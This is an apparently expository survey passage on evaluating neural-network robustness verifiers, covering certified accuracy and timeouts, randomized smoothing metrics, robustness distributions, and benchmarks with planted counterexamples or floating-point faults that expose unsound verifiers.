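For his benchmark, Challenging Certified Training, Kaulen trained the networks with MTL-IBP, which mixes a loss on attacked images with an interval bound. The benchmark has a standard CNN-7 and a wider version for each of three combinations of data set and radius. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues give the first three columns of the table below, in percent, and the last column is calculated from those columns.

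| Data and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | True robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 66.04 to 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 60.28 to 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 35.49 to 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 34.60 to 35.92 |
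| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 27.81 to 30.17 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 28.35 to 32.36 |

The standard CNN-7 for 2/255 has higher clean and certified accuracy than any certified-training result quoted earlier for that radius. But α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, and those runs alone took about 832 hours. Kaulen argues that better certified training has limited practical value if nobody can complete the proofs within a reasonable budget, and he proposed the benchmark to measure progress on that problem.

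The last column gives the possible range of true robust accuracy. Verified images are robust, misclassified or falsified images are not, and undecided images could be either. True robust accuracy is therefore at least the certified accuracy and at most the certified accuracy plus the undecided share.

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy favours the standard network by 5.76 points. But the wide network's range contains the whole of the standard network's range, so the table doesn't settle which of the two is more robust. Suppose that the same share r of the undecided images is really robust for both networks. Their true robust accuracies are then

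> CNN-7: 66.04 + 6.58r
> Wide CNN-7: 60.28 + 14.33r

These are equal when r is about 0.74. If more than three quarters of the undecided images are robust, the wide network is more robust, although its certified accuracy is much lower.

Such a high share is plausible. Troxell and colleagues point out that attacks often find counterexamples for fragile images quickly, so most images with no known counterexample after 1,000 seconds may well be robust. But some undecided images have counterexamples. In the competition, Vibecheck found one that α,β-CROWN had missed. The two networks might also have different values of r.

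The ranges also overlap for the other two pairs, but the evidence more clearly favors one network in each. At 8/255, the standard network is ahead whenever r is the same for both networks. The wide network could lead only if at least two thirds of its undecided images were robust and the share for the standard network were much lower. On TinyImageNet, the wide network has both higher certified accuracy and more undecided images, so it is ahead whenever r is the same for both.

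### Checking the assumptions

The lower end of each range depends on α,β-CROWN being sound. In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, it completed 1,982 proofs and had one incorrect result, which could have been a false proof or a missing counterexample. If it was a false proof, the same error rate would imply about three false proofs among the 6,604 for the standard network at 2/255, or 0.03 percentage points. Some false proofs may have gone unnoticed, but only a far higher error rate would matter much compared with a range 6.58 points wide.

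On the benchmark, no tool contradicted any of α,β-CROWN's 27 proofs. This is limited evidence that the verifier is reliable, because one with a 10% error rate would get all 27 proofs right about 6% of the time.

The upper end is correct only if the counterexamples are valid and the timeouts include every undecided image. If α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on some images and Kaulen didn't count those as timeouts, the upper end is too low. The standard network at 2/255 allows a rough check. Subtracting its certified and undecided shares from its clean accuracy leaves 10.92% of the test images, which must be correctly labeled images that α,β-CROWN falsified. For the MTL-IBP network that *CTBENCH* trained at this radius, attacks succeeded on 11.13%. The two networks differ, but the figures are close enough that a large number of uncounted failures is unlikely.

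The timeouts probably all fell on correctly classified images, because a verifier that checks the original image first settles a misclassified one immediately. Wang and colleagues skipped misclassified images in their tests on 200 images. The description of Kaulen's benchmark doesn't cover how he handled them, but the ranges hold in either case. If 100 of the wide network's 1,433 timeouts at 2/255 were on misclassified images, its true robust accuracy would be at most 73.61%, and the range in the table would be correct but one percentage point wider than necessary.

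### From 60,000 tasks to 60 instances

Running all 60,000 tasks would far exceed the competition's six-hour budget, so Kaulen sampled ten images per network according to how long α,β-CROWN had taken on each one.

| α,β-CROWN's original result | Images per network | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved in 0 to 10 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| Solved in 10 to 100 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| Solved in 100 to 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |
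| Timed out | 3 | 18 |

Timeouts account for 4.99% of the original tasks and 30% of the benchmark, so α,β-CROWN had solved 42 of the 60 instances (70%) before the competition began. In the competition it solved 38 (63.3%), with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. No other tool did better, so its normalised score was 100.

The same verifier solved 95.0% of the tasks in one table and 63.3% in another. The choice of images accounts for 25.0 of the 31.7 points of difference. The other 6.7 points are a net loss of four instances, and the two runs differed in too many ways for that loss to be good evidence about the verifier.

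One difference was that many of the hardest instances must have had less time in the competition than the 1,000 seconds allowed in Kaulen's original run. The competition's 60 time limits add up to six hours, an average of 360 seconds per instance. They weren't all equal, because NeuralSAT earned points for a proof that took 531 seconds. But if the 36 instances that had originally needed more than 100 seconds had each kept the 1,000-second limit, their limits alone would have added up to ten hours.

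The competition hardware may also have been slower than the hardware Kaulen used for the original run. α,β-CROWN ran on an Amazon machine with an Nvidia A10G graphics processor in the competition. Kaulen doesn't name the machine for the original run, but he and his colleagues used much faster H100 processors in their study of certified training, and he may have used them here too.

The configuration may also have differed, since Kaulen had used α,β-CROWN's standard settings, whereas its developers prepared a special version for the competition. If that version solved any of the 18 instances that had originally timed out, it must have failed on more than four of the others, but the totals don't show whether this happened.

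### Converting between the two measures

The general conversion requires four counts from the N test images: M misclassified, V verified, F correctly classified but falsified by the verifier, and U undecided. If all the timeouts fell on correctly classified images, the counts for the two networks at 2/255 are as follows.

| | CNN-7 | Wide CNN-7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misclassified (M) | 1,646 | 1,463 |
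| Verified (V) | 6,604 | 6,028 |
| Falsified (F) | 1,092 | 1,076 |
| Undecided (U) | 658 | 1,433 |
| Total (N) | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The published measures are then

> clean accuracy = (V + F + U) / N
> certified accuracy = V / N
> solve rate = (M + V + F) / N

If a benchmark designer leaves out the misclassified images, the solve rate becomes (V + F) / (V + F + U). This lowers the rate from 93.4% to 92.1% for the standard network and from 85.7% to 83.2% for the wide network.

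When the solve rate covers the whole test set, the undecided share is one minus the solve rate, so the bounds on true robust accuracy become

> certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ certified accuracy + (1 − solve rate).

Certified accuracy is the lower end of the range that contains a network's true robust accuracy, and the solve rate determines the width of that range. At 8/255, both networks have a solve rate of almost 98.7%, so their true robust accuracy is known to within 1.4 points. That accuracy is low, which readers couldn't tell from the solve rate alone.

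If Kaulen had published only clean and certified accuracy, readers would know only that the wide network's true robust accuracy at 2/255 was between 60.28% and 85.37%, a range of 25 points. The number of timeouts narrows that range to 14 points, and narrows the standard network's range from 17.5 points to 6.6. Without the timeout counts, readers also couldn't tell whether the wide network's lower certified accuracy came from counterexamples or from unfinished proofs. It came from unfinished proofs, since α,β-CROWN falsified slightly fewer correctly classified images for the wide network than for the standard one.

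Publishing only the solve rate would leave out even more information. The standard network's solve rate of 93.42% and clean accuracy of 83.54% are consistent with any certified accuracy from 0 to 76.96%. Competition tables avoid part of this problem by listing proofs and counterexamples separately. If a benchmark consisted of a whole test set at one radius, dividing the number of proofs by the number of instances would give the certified accuracy. If it were a random sample of that set, the same calculation would give an estimate.

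The four counts don't show which images belong to each group. A list of each image's outcome would let someone with a better verifier run it only on the undecided images. For the two networks at 2/255, that would mean 2,091 runs instead of 20,000. The old proofs and counterexamples would remain valid because they are facts about the network, whichever tool found them.

### Reweighting the 60 instances

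Kaulen's sample deliberately overrepresents hard images. In principle, one could correct for this by weighting each result by the number of test images it represents. That requires knowing how many images fall in each runtime band for each network, and which band each instance came from, but the benchmark's description gives only the number of timeouts.

The following example uses the real number of timeouts for the standard network at 2/255 and invented sizes for the other bands.

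| Band | Images | Instances | Images per instance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 10 seconds | 8,900 | 2 | 4,450 |
| 10 to 100 seconds | 300 | 2 | 150 |
| 100 to 1,000 seconds | 142 | 3 | 47 |
| Timed out | 658 | 3 | 219 |

Suppose a new verifier solves every instance in the two fastest bands, two of the three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and one of the three timeouts. Its raw solve rate is seven out of ten, or 70%. The weighted estimate is (8,900 + 300 + 95 + 219) / 10,000, or 95.1%.

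The same calculation gives a very poor estimate of certified accuracy. The 0 to 10 second band contains most of the test set, including easy proofs, easy counterexamples and probably the misclassified images, but only two instances represent it. The band contributes 89 points to the estimate if the verifier proves both, but 44.5 if it proves one and falsifies the other. Two images are enough to estimate how much of the band a verifier can solve, since nearly any verifier can solve it, but too few to estimate what share of the band is robust.

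Reusing Kaulen's original results avoids this problem. α,β-CROWN has already proved 66.04% of the images for the standard network, so only the timeouts are still open:

> new certified accuracy ≈ old certified accuracy + undecided share × share of sampled timeouts proved.

If the new verifier proves one of the three sampled timeouts, the estimated proportion that at least one of the two verifiers certifies is 66.04 + 6.58 / 3, or about 68.2%. The calculation uses no information about the other bands, but it does require identifying the three timeouts among the ten instances and looking up the new verifier's result on each. The competition's shorter time limits would make the estimate too low for a verifier that could use the full 1,000 seconds.

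Three images per network are also too few for a precise estimate. If the new verifier can prove half of all timeouts, the standard error is 1.9 points for the standard network and 4.1 points for the wide one. Reducing the wide network's standard error to half a point would require about 205 sampled timeouts. At up to 1,000 seconds each, these could take 57 hours, while the competition allows six hours for all six networks.

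## Randomized smoothing and robustness distributions: results without a single radius

Every certified accuracy quoted so far holds at one radius, which the researchers picked before running the verifier. Two other approaches give each image its own radius. Randomized smoothing calculates this radius from a random sample of noisy copies of the image. A robustness distribution comes from running an ordinary verifier on the same image at many radii.

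### How smoothing certifies an image

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and build a second classifier g from it. To label an image x, g runs f on copies of x with random noise added to every pixel value, and returns the most likely label:

> g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(x + η) = c), where η is drawn from N(0, σ²I).

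The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value. It is the same for every image.

Suppose f gives label A to a share p_A of the noisy copies. If an attacker changes x by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ, but the old and new clouds still overlap heavily when δ is small compared with the noise. Cohen and colleagues work out which f, among all those with the same p_A, would lose the most votes for A. It is one that divides the inputs with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and its share of votes for A falls to

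> Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z, and ‖δ‖₂ is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Label A keeps its majority while this share is above one half, so g can't change its label within the radius

> R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

A more general formula, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), also uses p_B, the share of the runner-up label. Replacing p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, gives the simpler formula. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the general formula can certify an image when p_A is below one half, but that the simpler formula makes the confidence level easier to control.

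Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as a guess.
2. Run f on 100,000 new copies and count the votes for that label.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

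If σ = 0.5 and 80,000 of the 100,000 copies get label A, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.796, Φ⁻¹(0.796) is about 0.83, and the certified radius is 0.41. With the same vote share but only 100 copies, the lower bound drops to about 0.65 and the radius to 0.20. With 50,300 votes out of 100,000, the lower bound is just under one half, so the procedure abstains.

The proof uses no facts about f except its votes, so f can be arbitrarily large. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. However, because the formula also uses only the votes, it can understate g's robustness. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius follows from p_A and p_B alone, but they also construct a g that assigns the same label everywhere and for which the formula gives a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

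### Why smoothing results need their own table

The certified accuracy of a smoothed classifier g at radius r is the share of test images that get the correct label and a certified radius of at least r. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report 49% at a radius of 0.5. Unlike the certified accuracies in earlier sections, this figure describes g, and the underlying network f gets no guarantee. Using the guarantee means deploying g, which a program approximates by running f on many noisy copies of each image. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds and the program abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can also push the vote close to a tie, which makes the program abstain often even though the ideal g would still return the right label.

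The guarantee is also probabilistic. Each certificate has a chance of up to 0.1% of being false, so certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images could produce up to ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues call their figures "approximate" for this reason. An error of 0.1 percentage points hardly affects the comparison of two smoothed classifiers, but a sound deterministic verifier must not issue any false certificates.

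The difference in norms matters more. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by at most 2/255 gives an ℓ2 change of at most √3072 × 2/255, or 0.43. A smoothing certificate for 0.5 therefore also covers the usual ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compares classifiers on CIFAR-10 and reports a highest certified accuracy of 59.3% at 0.5, so that classifier also reaches at least 59.3% at 2/255. Kaulen's standard CNN-7 reached 66.04%. At 8/255 the same calculation requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and the best smoothed classifier certifies only about 23%, compared with 35% for certified training. But the conversion gives only a lower bound, and it is unfair to smoothing because most of the ℓ2 ball lies outside the range of changes that the ℓ∞ radius allows.

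On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 500 images, because each took 110 seconds. The sampling error on the 49% is therefore about 2.2 percentage points. They certified the full CIFAR-10 test set, at 15 seconds per image.

Randomized smoothing runs can't time out. Every image gets the same number of noisy copies, so a cactus plot would be a nearly flat line. The procedure doesn't search for counterexamples, so an image that it fails to certify at some radius may still be robust there. The number of copies plays the role of the timeout, since using more copies gives larger certified radii and higher certified accuracy.

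### From a curve to an average

Because each image has its own radius, one run gives the certified accuracy at every r. The table shows Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at some of these radii. Gaussian training trains f on noisy images. CAT-RS, a 2023 method, uses different losses for easy and hard images. Sun and colleagues built the "easy-image" method to test their criticism. Certified accuracies are in percent.

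| σ | Training | Average radius | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 0.486 | 81.3 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Easy-image | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
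| 1.0 | CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 19.3 |
| 1.0 | Easy-image | 0.844 | 42.0 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 25.6 | 20.6 |

Each curve drops abruptly to zero at about 3.8σ, the largest radius that 100,000 copies of an image can certify. An image gets this radius when all the copies receive the same label. With σ = 0.25 the limit is 0.95, so the zero at r = 1.0 results from the choice of noise level and number of copies and doesn't mean that g is fragile there.

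The curve doesn't limit the reader to one radius, but the researcher still has to choose σ. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. Cohen and colleagues reported results with the best σ for each radius, as Sun and colleagues also recommend. This is a fair way to compare training methods, but the resulting figures come from several classifiers. For example, the ImageNet classifier that certifies 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 can't certify any at 1.0. Letting σ vary from image to image doesn't easily solve the problem. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives counterexamples in which the certified radius becomes invalid because another image within that radius has a sufficiently different σ.

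Many papers reduce the certified-accuracy curve to the average certified radius (ACR), the mean of the radii over all test images, with zero for each misclassified image. The ACR equals the area under the curve. For example, if two of three images have radii of 0.9 and 0.3 and the third is misclassified, the ACR is 0.4. The curve is at two thirds up to a radius of 0.3 and at one third from there to 0.9, and each part has an area of 0.2.

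The ACR doesn't require choosing a radius, which makes it convenient for ranking methods, but it still depends on σ. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that the ACR rises with σ up to a point between 0.5 and 1.0 and then falls. The Gaussian rows above follow the same pattern.

### The case against the average

Sun and colleagues argue that the ACR is a poor metric and that researchers should stop using it. They surveyed 13 smoothing papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customised the model and claimed a state-of-the-art result, and seven of those based the claim on the ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

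Their simplest argument compares two classifiers on a test set with two equally common classes. The first gives every image the same label, so it gets half the images right, and noise never changes its prediction. The second is right on every image, with p_A = 0.9. With σ = 1 and 50 noisy copies per image, the constant classifier has the higher ACR, 0.565 to 0.544. With 100 copies its ACR is lower, 0.750 to 0.756, and with 200 it is higher again, 0.913 to 0.909. After that it stays higher, because the constant classifier's radii grow without limit as the number of copies increases, while the other classifier's radii can't exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28. At the usual 100,000 copies, the constant classifier's ACR is about 1.9.

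Fixed-radius certified accuracy can also favor the constant classifier. At a radius of 1.5, the constant classifier has a certified accuracy of 50% and the useful one has zero. But at a radius of 1.0, the useful one has 100% and the constant one has 50%. Both results are visible in the two classifiers' curves but not in the average.

The ACR also weights improvements in p_A very unevenly. With σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases an image's radius from 2.3 to 3.0. On an image where f almost never predicts the right label, p_A would have to rise from 0 to 0.76 for the same gain, because the radius stays at zero until p_A exceeds one half.

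To find out whether this had influenced training methods, Sun and colleagues deliberately trained for easy images. They dropped training images with low p_A partway through, which left 80% of the images at σ = 0.5. They also sampled the remaining images more often the larger their certified radius, and searched for noise of the same size that would make f fail on images that were otherwise easy for it. In the table above, this method has the highest ACR, but at r = 0 it is 9.4 points below Gaussian training. On ImageNet, it achieved 85% to 97% of the best published method's ACR gain over Gaussian training.

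The experiment supports the main criticism, with two reservations. First, the record on CIFAR-10 is clear only at σ = 1.0. At 0.25 and 0.5, the averages over three runs were 0.561 and 0.759, which tie with 0.562 and 0.757 for CAT-RS. Second, ignoring hard images reduced accuracy less than one might expect. When Sun and colleagues made only this change, at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at r = 0 was 68.4%, almost the same as the 68.7% for Gaussian training, and higher at every other radius they list. Using only the adversarial noise gave 63.4% at r = 0, so much of the loss at short radii seems to come from that step. They also accept that the field has made real progress at large radii.

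They recommend publishing the distribution of p_A over the test set when results should hold under different budgets. Readers can use it to calculate the certified accuracy for any radius, number of copies and confidence level without running the network again. For the easy-image classifier with σ = 1.0, certifying a radius of 0.5 with 100 copies and 99% confidence requires a p_A of at least 0.81. This holds for 31.6% of the images, so that is the expected certified accuracy, compared with 36.5% under the usual budget. One classifier is better than another under every budget if more of its images exceed each value of p_A from 0.5 to 1. Often neither classifier meets this condition, and the choice between them then depends on the radius.

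### Searching for each image's critical radius

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) keep the original network, the ℓ∞ norm and a deterministic verifier. For each correctly classified image, they look for the critical radius, the largest at which the network is still robust. They call the distribution of these radii over a set of images the robustness distribution.

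They find the critical radius by a form of binary search. A proof of robustness at one radius also holds at every smaller radius, and a counterexample also holds at every larger one, so each result narrows the range. Their grid for MNIST has 200 radii, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. If the verifier proves the image robust at 0.003 and finds a counterexample at 0.005, the critical radius lies between the two, and they record 0.003. They usually run the verifier at two radii at once and cancel one run if the result of the other makes it unnecessary.

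The main experiment covered 12 ordinary, fully connected MNIST networks, using the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. At a radius of 0.012, the network net was robust on 100% of the training images it classified correctly, and relu_4_1024 on 93%. At 0.04, the figures were 49% for net and 66% for relu_4_1024. Certified accuracy counts all 100 images, including misclassified ones, which gives about 99% for net and 86% for relu_4_1024 at the smaller radius, and 49% and 61% at the larger one. Under both measures, the ranking of the two networks depends on the radius, so a result at only one of these radii would mislead readers interested in the other.

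The distributions of critical radii did not differ significantly between training and test images, but the same image could have very different critical radii on different networks. On test images, the rank correlation of critical radii between two networks averaged 0.39.

This took far more computation than testing at one radius. The 2,301 searches took 8,132 CPU hours, or about 3.5 hours each, for small networks on the easiest of the usual data sets. At that rate, a full test set of 10,000 images would take about four CPU years per network.

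The searches also show unusually clearly how little we may learn about a network from a solve rate. On the training images, Bosman and colleagues compared running one radius at a time with running two. Of the queries that weren't cancelled, the verifier answered about 60% in the first case and 97% in the second, a difference due mostly to out-of-memory errors. Both searches still found the same critical radii.

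### When the critical radius becomes an interval

If the verifier proves an image robust at 3/255, finds a counterexample at 8/255, and runs out of time at every radius it tries in between, the critical radius is known only to lie between those two values. At 5/255 the image counts as undecided, as in the fixed-radius case. Bosman and colleagues record the lower end of this interval, call its width the verification gap, and say an image has a critical termination if a timeout or memory error occurred inside the interval.

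On the 12 ordinary MNIST networks, only 61 of the 2,301 searches had a critical termination. Results were much worse for larger or adversarially trained networks, even with up to an hour per query. The table gives some figures for test images. "Unsolved" means the verifier answered no query for the image.

| Network | Training | Critical terminations | Unsolved | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
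| MNIST, relu_4_1024 | Ordinary | 19.4% | 0% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, relu_4_1024 | Adversarial (PGD) | 31.2% | 0% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, convMedG | Ordinary | 78.0% | 0% | 0.016 |
| Traffic signs, cnn_deep_game | Adversarial (PGD) | 100% | 0% | 0.048 |
| CIFAR-10, 7_1024 | Ordinary | 43.9% | 29.8% | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, conv_big | Adversarial (PGD) | 50.9% | 47.2% | 0.046 |

The intervals for relu_4_1024 are narrow enough to show a clear effect of training. Adversarial training raised the network's mean critical radius on test images from 0.073 to 0.290 but lowered its clean accuracy from 94% to 78%. The average gaps for the traffic-sign network and conv_big are about 12/255, wider than the standard radius of 8/255. Bosman and colleagues excluded the CIFAR-10 networks from further analysis because the distributions were too imprecise.

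The search makes timeouts more likely because it moves towards the critical radius, where margins are narrow and instances are hardest. Robustness distributions therefore remove the choice of radius most successfully on networks that verifiers already handle well. On other networks, the recorded lower ends depend heavily on the verifier. *DualApp* (2022) describes the largest certified radius as a measure of both the network's robustness and the verifier's precision, so a better verifier can shift the whole distribution without changing the network.

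The results may also depend on which images are chosen, because about 100 images give only a rough estimate. For five of the networks, Bosman and colleagues repeated the search on 400 other training images and found no significant difference from the first sample. With about 100 images, a statistical test didn't reject a log-normal distribution for 11 of the 12 networks, so they hope a formula could eventually replace many of these searches. With 400 images, the test no longer supported a log-normal distribution, which they attribute to how the test behaves with large samples and values on a grid. The log-normal curve may also be only an approximation, and relying on it would be riskiest for estimates about the few images with very small critical radii.

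## SoundnessBench and related tests: when a counted result is wrong

Certified accuracy and the solved count are both calculated as if every reported proof were correct. A bug that makes a verifier report false proofs therefore raises both figures, which looks like progress.

Running the network on a claimed counterexample shows whether it is real. A false proof is discovered, in VNN-COMP as elsewhere, only if someone finds a counterexample that the verifier missed. If nobody finds one, the proof may be right or the search may have been too weak.

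*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the verifier Marabou claimed proofs for every instance of the vision transformer benchmark in 2023. No entrant had a counterexample to any of them, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used. Without known counterexamples, the benchmark also can't show whether ACT's perfect result in 2026 is sound.

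### Hiding counterexamples during training

Zhou and colleagues built instances with known counterexamples that attacks don't find. They start from random points with random labels. For half the points, they pick a second point close to the edge of the allowed region by changing every coordinate by 98% to 100% of the radius. They then train a small network to give this second point the wrong label.

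The training loss has two parts. The first raises the wrong label's score at the planted point until it leads by 0.01, then stops, because a larger lead would make the point easier to find. The second is adversarial training, which teaches the network to label the rest of the region correctly. The two parts conflict, and correcting the network at one attacked point tends to make it mislabel points from earlier rounds. Zhou and colleagues therefore train on the attacked points from the last 300 rounds together. In a test that used only the latest round's points, no counterexample stayed hidden.

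SoundnessBench planted 260 counterexamples in 26 networks and then ran much stronger attacks, including PGD with 5,000 steps and 1,000 restarts. The attacks failed to find 206 of the counterexamples. On one network with a perturbation radius of 0.5, moving a planted point by about 0.0003 restored the correct label, which helps explain why attacks miss these points.

Any "verified" result on these 206 instances is false. The next table gives the number of false proofs each verifier produced with 100 seconds per instance, calculated from the published percentages. Verifiers that use branch and bound can split either the range of an input or the on/off state of a unit inside the network.

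| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting units | 10 of 206 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 of 206 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting units | 10 of 206 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 of 206 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 | tanh, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 | – |
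| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | – |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which had a fault in its treatment of average pooling, a layer that replaces each block of neighbouring values with its mean. The library assumed that each block starts where the previous one ends. On networks where this wasn't so, it returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the fault. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in its interaction with the Gurobi solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

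The shared fault shows that agreement between two good verifiers, a common reason for trusting a result, is much weaker evidence when both use the same code to compute their bounds.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou have clean records, but they had little opportunity to go wrong where the others did. Neither could run the vision transformers, which is why their totals are lower, and neither proved anything on the ordinary instances of the average-pooling and tanh networks.

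SoundnessBench can also miss serious bugs, so a clean result is weak evidence of soundness, even though a false proof is conclusive evidence of a bug. Zhou and colleagues damaged α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the radius and the bounds inside the network. On the four networks they tested, no false proof appeared until the reduction reached 26% to 50%. Shrinking the radius by just over 2% already excludes the planted point, so the bug probably stayed hidden because the damaged verifiers still couldn't finish their proofs. In a second test, they made the verifiers discard a random share of the pieces at each step of branch and bound, and the first false proof appeared only when that share reached 38% to 45%.

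The α,β-CROWN team later proposed a version of SoundnessBench for VNN-COMP 2025. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every instance in it has a counterexample. A developer who knows this can avoid penalties by never reporting a proof on it. The original version mixes in 260 ordinary instances to prevent this.

### Instances with answers known by construction

Designers can also start from a problem whose answer they already know and turn it into a network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* introduces a benchmark, *NeuroCodeBench 2.0*, in which 96 logical formulas are turned into networks called SAT ReLU networks. Each formula is a list of clauses, and a clause is satisfied if at least one of its terms is true.

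Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. For a clause "a or b or c", a hidden unit computes ReLU(1 − a − b − c), with 1 − x standing for "not x". With inputs of 0 and 1, the unit gives 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The network has two outputs:

> y₁ = 1 − (sum of all the clause units)
> y₂ = sum over all variables of x − ReLU(2x − 1)

The second output is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The formula therefore has a solution if and only if some input gives y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, and that input is the counterexample.

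For the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂)", the first output is y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Setting x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 gives y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, so a verifier that reports a proof here is wrong. Setting both inputs to 0.5 also gives y₁ = 1, but this is not a counterexample because y₂ = 1.

To make a formula with a solution, the designers choose the solution first and add random clauses that agree with it. To make one without a solution, they start from the contradiction "x₁ and not x₁", then repeatedly replace a clause c with the pair "c or x" and "c or not x", which together mean the same as c. The benchmark has 48 formulas of each kind, with up to 144 variables. Including both kinds lets it expose both false proofs and false counterexamples. Rounding can't affect the planted solutions, because inputs of 0 and 1 make every value in the network a whole number. However,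 these networks look nothing like trained classifiers, so a verifier could handle them correctly and still have a fault in, say, average pooling.

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 instances built to be robust, and several reported violations. The team attributes many of these errors to numerical tolerances. For example, some verifiers failed when the radius was 99.9% of the exact radius at which robustness ends. The team also tested radii slightly above the exact one, where a counterexample must exist. A popular verifier reported false proofs because of a bug in how it handled output conditions joined by "or". Robustness instances need such conditions because an input is a counterexample if the first wrong label, or the second, or any other, scores at least as high as the correct one. The developers have fixed this bug too.

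Some of the 225 labels are less certain than others. For the 22 instances with polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues searched numerically inside the radius for a point where the network's label changes, using 50 random starts, and kept the instance if they found none. Such a search can miss a point, so a violation reported on one of these instances should be checked before it is treated as a verifier error.

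### Rounding and the network that actually runs

The proofs described so far concern a network as a mathematical function of exact real numbers. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. Most machine-learning software uses 32-bit floating point by default, in which the whole numbers above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 are no longer all available. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so

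> 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

The order of operations matters as well. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives the correct answer of 1.

Rounding can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. SoftSign, a function used in some networks, computes x / (1 + |x|), which never falls as x rises. At x = 15 it gives exactly 0.9375. At x = 15.00000286, the denominator should be 16.00000286, but floating-point numbers are spaced further apart above 16, so it rounds up to 16.00000381 and the result falls to 0.93749994. A verifier that works with real numbers would correctly prove that SoftSign never decreases, but the program would still violate that property.

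Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this gap to build an attack. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the exact network, and practically sound if they hold for the network as it runs. They gave an MNIST classifier an extra unit that computes a sum like the one above, and used the unit's output to switch on a hidden fault. One of their networks labels 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

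The test covered eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. Every image is vulnerable once the fault is switched on, so the correct certified accuracy was 0%. All ten configurations missed the fault that depended on precision. Three other networks had faults that depended on the order of addition. All ten detected the easiest of these, four detected the second, and none detected the hardest. The verifiers that failed included complete and incomplete ones, and tools based on intervals, linear bounds and zonotopes.

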